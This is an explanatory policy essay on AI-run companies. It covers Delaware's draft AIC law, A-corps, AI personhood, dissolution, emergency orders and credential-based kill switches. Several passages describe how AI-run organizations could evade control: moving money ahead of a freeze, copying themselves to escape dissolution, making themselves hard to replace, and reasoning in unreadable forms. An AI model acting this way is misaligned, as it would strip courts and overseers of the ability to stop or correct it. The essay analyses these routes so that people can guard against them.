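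Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not adequately justified it. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the Wilmington lawyer who was the bill's main drafter, had already given the local news site Spotlight Delaware the usual defense, that an AIC would shield its owner "like any limited liability company". Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee behind the draft, argued that AI agents are already trading and that it is unclear who is responsible for their mistakes.

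Zeberkiewicz is right that owners can already obtain limited liability, and an AIC would have capital and record-keeping duties that an LLC does not. But an LLC normally acts through people, who are personally liable for wrongs they commit. When an AI agent takes over their work, victims no longer have those people to sue, but the owner still has limited liability. The draft preserves claims based on the member's own conduct, so a member that carelessly chose a defective agent might still have to pay. If the member was careful and the agent caused harm anyway, only the capital requirement protects the victims.

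Spotlight Delaware's reporter asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He conceded that it could but did not believe any company would try. The committee could refuse such an application, and federal regulators would make their own decision. Still, a legislature that excludes banking by name could also exclude other businesses in which one accident would cost more than any capital the company is likely to have.

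The state's financial interest is another reason for critics to be suspicious. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission in June that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The same official would run the sandbox, set the minimum capital and chair the committee that admits applicants. The capital requirement might still be high enough, but an independent regulator or an insurer would be a more credible judge of that.

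Meyer's office answered that it was reviewing Comer's letter. Comer's inquiry may not last, because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) reports that the committee's incoming chair, Robert Garcia, is preparing investigations of people close to the president. As of November 19, nobody had introduced the AIC bill in Delaware's legislature. Supporters expect to introduce it in 2027, and it will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

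### The A-corp

Delaware's plan assumes that officials can tell which agent manages which company. That may become difficult when one AI model runs as thousands of copies that share memory, exchange tasks and disappear when they finish. If a copy defrauds a customer, deleting it accomplishes little because the others remain. Punishing every copy would also punish many that had no part in the fraud.

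*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law needs for AIs. A thin identity connects an AI's action to a human responsible for it, as a license plate connects a car to its owner. A thick identity picks out a lasting unit with stable goals of its own that can respond to legal rewards and punishments. A thin identity is enough to bill a human for what an AI did, but that human may have had no practical way to predict or prevent it. Deterring the AI itself would also require a thick identity.

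Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems manage. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Registered human owners would supply the thin identity, and the thick identity would develop from the managers' interest in the company's property. If an A-corp has $5 million and its AI managers want to spend it on medical research, they have a reason to deny access to any AI that would spend it on something else, including an unreliable copy of themselves. An A-corp that let in such systems would waste its money and lose business to better-organized ones. Over time, each surviving A-corp would act fairly consistently, whatever mix of copies did its work.

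Courts would then not have to decide what counts as a single AI. They could fine the A-corp, which would leave its managers less money to spend on what they wanted. The law already treats large companies this way, though their staff may change completely between an offense and the penalty.

The argument works only if the managers care about the A-corp's money for long enough. A system that pursues one short task, or expects its developer to replace it next month, might not be deterred by a fine a year away. Managers could also move the money to a new A-corp before the victims sued, as the waste hauler's owner moved the trucks. Fraudulent-transfer law would apply, but someone would have to trace the money first.

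An A-corp with consistent goals could also have harmful ones. The threat of a fine might deter it from breaking the law, but like the tobacco company, it could still do harm that the law permits.

### The case against AI personhood

A more direct approach would make the AI system itself a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons", so that they could pay for damage they caused. The idea met strong opposition from AI researchers and lawyers, and the Commission did not take it up.

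*Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) examines two kinds of argument for giving AI systems legal personality: that it would fill gaps in liability, and that a sufficiently humanlike system would deserve it. Chesterman accepts that a legislature could create such a status, as it does for corporations, but finds neither kind of argument sufficient. When an AI system causes harm, the law can usually hold its maker, owner or user responsible. Giving the system legal personality could let those people shift the blame to something with no money except what they chose to give it.

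The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, also opposes legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho banned it in 2022 and Utah in 2024. But software can get most of the practical benefits of personhood through a company. In Bayern's method only the LLC is a legal person, so a court might find that these bans do not apply. A broader bill, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It might still not cover a company whose human manager approved everything a program suggested.

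Supporters of AI-run companies can answer that holding humans responsible works only if those humans can be found. An agent that has earned its own money and rents its own servers may no longer have an obvious owner, whereas a registered company would at least have an address and assets. This is a good reason to require registration but a weaker one to grant limited liability, because a state could require everyone who deploys an autonomous agent to hold capital, keep a log and make disclosures, and still hold them liable for what the agent does. Delaware offers limited liability because its program is voluntary and needs to attract applicants, which a compulsory licensing law would not need to do.

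The main designs differ in whom they leave responsible.

| Design | Who pays for harm | Who can stop the entity | Who knows what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC without members | The LLC, from whatever it owns | A court, if someone brings a case | Perhaps nobody except the software |
| Delaware's AIC | The AIC, from required capital; its member in cases of fraud, willful lawbreaking or business outside its purpose, and possibly if capital is too low | The member, the secretary of state, the sandbox committee or a court | The member and officials, through a log the agent writes; counterparties learn the basic terms |
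| A-corp | The A-corp; its owners normally lose only their investment | A court, and the owners as far as their rights allow | Its AI managers; the public can identify the human owners |
| No separate status for the AI | The business or person that uses it, or its maker | The user, or a regulator acting against the user | The user, to the extent that the user keeps records |

Even if a state refuses AI systems any separate status, victims may not be paid in full, because the business that uses the agent may have as little money as the waste hauler, and the agent's maker may have done nothing wrong. Compulsory insurance would help victims under every design in the table, and a state could adopt it without deciding whether software may manage a company.

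## Would dissolution stop an AI-run organization?

Dissolution would probably stop an AI-run shop, which needs a lease, a bank account and suppliers. It would have much less effect on a program that earns and spends cryptocurrency online. For organizations in between, the result depends on how much of their business needs legal recognition, and on whether officials act before the organizations move their money and software.

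### The case that an off-switch already exists

Alexander and Simon wrote their October 2026 paper in reply to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others, who fear that giving rights to AI systems would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. They answer that the law distinguishes natural persons, such as human beings, whose rights no state can revoke, from corporate persons, which exist because a state registered them and which the state can dissolve. If an AI system held rights only through a company, a court would not have to weigh its right to exist against human safety.

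A human trader whose company loses its charter can still sign a lease, open a bank account and sue in their own name. Software can't do these things in its own name, so it would lose the ability to do them when the company lost its charter. An AI-run company therefore depends on its charter more than a human-run one does, and the state could withdraw the charter without understanding the model or getting its cooperation.

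But Alexander and Simon overstate how freely states can use the power. They call it discretionary, which is truer of a legislature that has reserved the right to repeal charters than of an attorney general, who has to persuade a judge. In the NRA's case, the judge dismissed the dissolution claims before trial.

The paper's argument also concerns what the law would permit, and mostly leaves out what dissolution would physically stop. Elsewhere, the paper describes an off-switch as a reversible pause that preserves a system's data, and a kill switch as something that destroys the system. Dissolution neither pauses nor destroys the software.

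### What the organization would lose

A bank that learned of the dissolution would normally let only the receiver use the company's accounts. Customers could refuse to pay for new work, because the company could sue only to wind up its affairs. Suppliers would want payment in advance, because nobody would guarantee the company's promises. The company would also struggle to renew its insurance, employ people or keep any license that requires a legal entity.

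The software could keep running for as long as someone paid for its servers. It could spend any cryptocurrency whose private keys it held, since blockchain transactions don't require a corporate charter. It could also keep trading with anyone willing to pay in advance without a court's protection.

Suppose an AI-run company earns $1 million a month. Businesses pay $900,000 of this by bank transfer, two months after being invoiced, and individuals pay the other $100,000 in advance in cryptocurrency. Dissolution would end the bank transfers to the company and leave $1.8 million in unpaid invoices for the receiver to collect. If the servers cost $30,000 a month, the cryptocurrency would still cover them and the software could keep running. The loss of nine-tenths of the company's income might end the harm if the harm came from the business customers' orders, but would achieve little if the individuals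 were buying stolen data.

Appointing a receiver, which administrative dissolution would not do, could accomplish more than ending the charter alone. The receiver could take over the company's accounts with cloud providers and order those providers to stop the servers. Human executives usually hand over passwords because a judge can jail them for contempt of court. Software can't be jailed, so the receiver might have to go directly to the provider.

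Dissolution could also make an AI system that is still running harder to govern. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists this risk to government departments: an AI agent applies for a service after the company that deployed it has dissolved. Nobody would be legally responsible for what the agent did. A court could reduce this risk by ordering the receiver to shut down the company's agents before the company legally ceases to exist.

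### Copies of the same company

Dissolving one AI-run company might leave near-identical companies still operating. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) warn that companies run entirely by machines, which they call machine corporations or M-corps, would move society toward AI systems with enough rights to disempower humans. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, summarizes their central concern as software's ability, unlike people, to copy itself.

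Hoel and Aguirre add that the worst penalties an M-corp faces are a fine or dissolution, which gives it the advantage over human competitors that LoPucki described. Prosecutors might have to search millions or billions of documents recording the AI's reasoning for evidence of intent, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

But copying software is much easier than copying a business. A company that starts running another company's program does not also get $5 million, a refinery or a banking license. It still has to raise money and persuade customers to trust it. Copies may also compete with each other, and *How to Count AIs* predicts that A-corps will shut out unreliable copies. Duplication would help most in activities that need little capital and no reputation, such as fraud.

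LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* treats the mobility of algorithms, of assets and operations, and of entities as separate problems. Revoking a charter directly affects only one entity. A court can bind a whole group and the people behind it, as the federal courts did with Standard Oil. American injunctions also bind outsiders who knowingly help a defendant disobey. But officials first have to show that the companies belong together. The simplest evidence would be common human owners, but the Treasury no longer requires American companies to report who owns them.

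### How long a case takes

The table compares how long four cases from earlier sections took, from filing to final order, with the time it takes to form a company or move money.

| Event | Time | What affected it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's case against the Backpage companies | About 7 months | The companies agreed to the judgment |
| Delaware's case against the Manafort and Gates companies | About 13 months | The owners never replied |
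| Japan's case against the Unification Church | About 2 years 8 months | The church appealed to the Supreme Court |
| The federal case against Standard Oil | About 4 years 6 months | The company appealed to the Supreme Court |
| Forming a Delaware company | As little as an hour | The founder pays extra for the fastest service |
| Sending an instant bank payment | Seconds | Banks set limits and may stop suspicious transfers |

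Even Delaware's undefended case took more than a year, and a final order does not always take effect immediately. The Supreme Court gave Standard Oil about six months to break up, and Delaware postponed the Backpage cancellations until the criminal cases had ended.

The comparison exaggerates the advantage of speed in one respect, because an organization that needs a bank account or a license can't restart under another name as soon as it forms a new company. A founder can form a company in an hour, but a bank may take days or weeks to open its account, and a regulator may take months to grant it a license.

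Cases can also stall over questions that have little to do with the harm. Darbyshire (2026), in *$64 million question mark hangs over bid to shut down finance firm*, reports that a petition to wind up the Wilton Group, an Isle of Man financial business, is on hold until a court rules on the jurisdiction of an American judgment. One of the group's subsidiaries had collapsed, leaving 17,000 British pensioners in limbo.

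Courts have more reason to hesitate before dissolving an organization that other people rely on. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* describes a petition to dissolve AFRINIC, which allocates internet addresses across Africa. The case returns to Mauritius's Supreme Court in 2027, and one question is whether address services would continue without the registry. An AI-run company that operated a port or processed hospital bills would raise the same question, and its managers would have a reason to make themselves hard to replace.

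### Emergency orders

Before a case is decided, judges can issue a temporary restraining order, freeze assets or put a receiver in charge, sometimes on the day the government files suit. These orders are better suited than dissolution to an organization that can move quickly.

A temporary restraining order briefly forbids specified conduct. A US federal judge can issue one without notifying the defendant if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the defendant could be heard. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. To keep the restriction in place until trial, the government usually has to show that it is likely to win, and the judge also considers the harm to both sides and the public interest.

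An asset freeze stops a defendant from spending or moving property. It works because banks that receive the order risk penalties if they ignore it. In England, the applicant needs a good arguable case and evidence of a real risk that the defendant will put the assets out of reach. Private plaintiffs have a harder time in American federal courts. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets merely to protect a future award of damages. But government agencies that seek the return of money from fraud can often obtain a freeze.

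A receiver goes further by replacing the managers. The applicant usually has to show fraud or a serious danger that the property will disappear, and that a milder order would not be enough. A receiver would be especially useful against an AI-run company, since ordering the software to stop might accomplish nothing.

Courts can impose these remedies quickly once a regulator sues, but the regulator may take years to bring the case. In February 2009 the SEC sued Allen Stanford over a fraud of about $7 billion, and a federal judge froze the assets and appointed a receiver the same day. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency's examiners in Texas had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997, almost twelve years before the suit. Faster courts would not have shortened that delay, and a company run by software might be even harder to investigate if its records were false or unreadable.

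Speed also increases the risk of mistakes, because the judge hears only one side. In 2023 the SEC persuaded a federal judge in Utah to freeze the assets of Digital Licensing, a cryptocurrency company known as DEBT Box, by saying the company was moving money overseas. The judge later found that the SEC's lawyers had misled the court, lifted the freeze and ordered the agency to pay about $1.8 million in legal fees and costs.

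Alexander and Simon propose a way to combine speed with a fair hearing. They designed it for future AI systems that count as natural persons, but a state could adapt it to companies. A trusted monitoring system would suspend an AI that showed signs of danger, much as health officials quarantine people during an epidemic. A board of humans and AIs would then hold a hearing, with a representative speaking for the suspended system. Alexander and Simon rely partly on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court told judges to weigh what the affected person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that better safeguards would prevent, and what the government needs.

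A reversible suspension does better than dissolution on the first of these, because a company that wins its hearing can resume business. It may also meet less resistance. An AI manager that expects dissolution to take away everything it could use for its goals has a strong reason to move the money first, whereas one that expects a short suspension and a fair review has less to gain by evading it. This assumes that the manager trusts the state to provide both, and that it has not already done something that would justify closing the company permanently.

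### Building the order into the software

Some proposals would make AI systems respond to legal orders automatically. Blycha and her colleagues describe an arrangement in which a public registry links every AI agent to a legally responsible person. Each agent carries a digital credential that records whose authority it acts under and what it may do. Before each important action, separate software checks the action against the agent's permissions. The other party's software also checks that the credential is still valid.

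The paper calls the power to cancel an agent's credential a legal kill switch. Canceling one credential would also cancel those of any agents working under it, and the system would notify other businesses to refuse them. A decision by a binding authority or a change in legal status could trigger the cancellation, so a court's dissolution order could take effect throughout the network without a separate letter to each supplier. If credentials expired after an hour, a business that missed the notice could keep dealing with the agent for an hour at most. Where a sudden stop would be dangerous, officials could narrow the agent's permissions instead.

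The arrangement would cut an agent off from trade but might not stop it. Blycha and her colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prevent someone from copying an open-weight model, which anyone can download, onto hardware outside the system. They cite an October 2026 report from Anthropic, which found that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data center. They respond that an unregistered copy would have no credential and would get little from businesses that require one. This would work only if most useful businesses joined. Whoever controlled the registry could also exclude lawful agents as easily as dangerous ones. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress, would act on the software more directly.

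### Whether a state would still use its powers

A state may also come to need the organizations it could dissolve. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labor, soldiers and officials. Even dictators need people to staff the police. If AI systems took over most of this work, governments would depend more on those systems and the profits they generate, and could more easily neglect their citizens.

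The paper compares this future to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxes. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics. A state that depended on AI in the same way might still hold elections, but voters would have less influence over what it did.

The argument applies to dissolution even without a conspiracy. Suppose ten AI-run companies pay half of a state's taxes in equal shares. Closing one would cost the state 5% of its revenue, and the other nine might move elsewhere. Even if the attorney general had clear evidence of serious harm, the governor could say that the state could not afford the case. Governments already behave somewhat like this toward human-run companies, as when Delaware passed Senate Bill 21 and when federal prosecutors settled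 with HSBC.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also explains why one institution may fail to correct another. The tobacco industry used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. If a government taxed AI companies and paid the proceeds to people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on the government, and the government would depend on the companies' taxes. The payments would relieve poverty, but they would also make it harder for the government to close a company that funded them, and for the recipients to support closing it.

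*How to Count AIs* gives the most direct reply from supporters of AI-run companies. It predicts that AI will become a larger part of the economy whether or not the law recognizes A-corps, and suggests that governments could redistribute the gains. It argues that protection against other kinds of disempowerment has to be political, since humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good answer to the claim that banning A-corps would prevent dependence on AI, but a weak one to Kulveit and colleagues, who accept that people may keep the vote and doubt that it would still have much effect.

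The comparison with oil is also less decisive than it looks. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. *Position* (2026), which advocates a "token tax" on AI use, overstates the harm when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. Their example supports a narrower claim, that a government with its own income can provide for people materially while giving them little power.

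An AI-run company might have more influence over a government than an oil company does, because it could move its operations abroad, while an oil company cannot move its oil fields. Saudi Arabia took over its oil industry from American companies, but a state that seized an AI-run company might get little more than rented servers and lapsed software licenses. The state would be in a better position if the company relied on large data centers within its borders.

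*Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. An early tax could pay for regulators, but it would also start to make governments dependent on AI revenue, which is the danger the paper describes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other risks, including companies moving to places with lower taxes and lobbying that weakens the tax's design. A legislature could limit the dependence by putting AI revenue into a separate fund and paying for courts and regulators from other taxes, though a later legislature could undo this.

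Companies can also try to influence a government by spending money on elections. Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that an AI running a company would inherit the rights companies have won, including the right to spend money on elections. These rights belong to the company, but whoever manages it decides how to use them. Hawaii's and Montana's laws against corporate election spending would also apply to AI-run companies, if the laws survive in court.

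Governments still act against the largest AI developers. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued the OpenAI Foundation on November 16, 2026, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit shows that at least one state with a large AI industry is willing to take a developer to court. It is weak evidence of what that state would do if it depended on AI companies for most of its revenue, so present evidence can neither confirm nor rule out the forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

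### Ooki DAO, which never had a charter

An organization might avoid dissolution by never incorporating. Ooki DAO, for example, had no charter, office or directors. It was a decentralized autonomous organization, a group whose members vote with digital tokens and whose rules run partly as software on a blockchain. It controlled a system for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. The company bZeroX ran the system until 2021, when its two founders handed control to the DAO and told members that this would protect it from regulators.

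The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for running an unregistered trading business. The CFTC delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Supporters of the DAO objected that software and a scattered group of token holders could not be sued. Judge William Orrick ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which can be sued without a charter, and that it had received proper notice once the CFTC also served the founders, who held tokens.

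Nobody appeared for the DAO, and Orrick entered a default judgment in June 2023, less than nine months after the case began. He fined the DAO $643,542, permanently barred it from trading in the markets the CFTC regulates, and ordered it and the companies that hosted its website or registered its domain name to take the site offline.

Orrick could therefore do almost everything to Ooki DAO that a court could do to a corporation, except revoke its charter. The order to outside companies was the most practical part of the judgment, because those companies could be located and had a reason to obey. But no web host could delete the trading software, which was on public blockchains. The judgment is also weaker authority than a contested ruling would be, because the DAO did not defend itself.

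People who operate an organization without a charter lose limited liability. In March 2023 another federal judge in California allowed people who had lost money in a theft from the same trading system to sue token holders as partners. The risk of such lawsuits would give most human investors a reason to want a charter. It would not affect an organization with no human members, and a court would then have to rely on the companies that provided it with services to stop it.

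### Where control could rest instead

The most familiar approach is to hold human owners responsible. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it and responsibility for what it does. Argentina is considering a version of this rule. President Javier Milei proposed a new kind of "non-human" corporation in June 2026, but *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Promoters would therefore have much more reason to supervise the software than owners would under Delaware's draft, which generally protects owners from the company's debts.

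A law can hold a person responsible without proof that they did anything wrong. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that nobody can be truly accountable in some arrangements of AI systems, so governments can only hold humans liable regardless of fault or restrict the use of such systems. In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

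These rules are weak if the accountable human is someone paid to take the role, and Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to prevent this. The student who accepts £500 to become a director could also accept unlimited liability, but would have no money to pay damages. A state could require proof that the person can shut the system down, and insurance large enough to cover the harm the business might do.

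Banks offer a second point of control because most businesses need them and they already have to identify their customers. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that FATF could update its standards against money laundering to cut M-corps off from banks. A narrower rule might require a bank to confirm which human can stop an AI-run customer, and to close the account if nobody can. This rule would apply to a company regardless of which state chartered it. Issuers of the main dollar-backed cryptocurrencies can also freeze their tokens. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but an organization that holds it will usually have to convert it to ordinary money at an exchange to pay rent or wages.

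Bank controls can also harm lawful businesses. A bank that risks a large penalty for one bad customer and earns little from each good one may refuse all AI-run companies. Customers also have fewer protections against a bank than against a state, because a bank can usually close an account without a hearing. A court order that names the company and explains the reasons would take longer, but the company could challenge it more easily.

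Of the three, only computing providers can act directly on a running system. A cloud company can stop the servers, and a developer that offers its model over the internet can cut off a customer's access within minutes. Officials could get a restraining order against the AI-run company and send it to both, as happened with web hosts under Orrick's judgment. The provider could preserve the data while the court decided, so the company could resume if it won. This would be much closer than dissolution to the off-switch Alexander and Simon have in mind.

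Providers may not know what their customers' software is doing, and a provider in another country may ignore an American order. An organization could also run an open-weight model on its own machines. Officials would then have to find and seize the hardware, which is a job for investigators and police whether or not the organization still has a charter.
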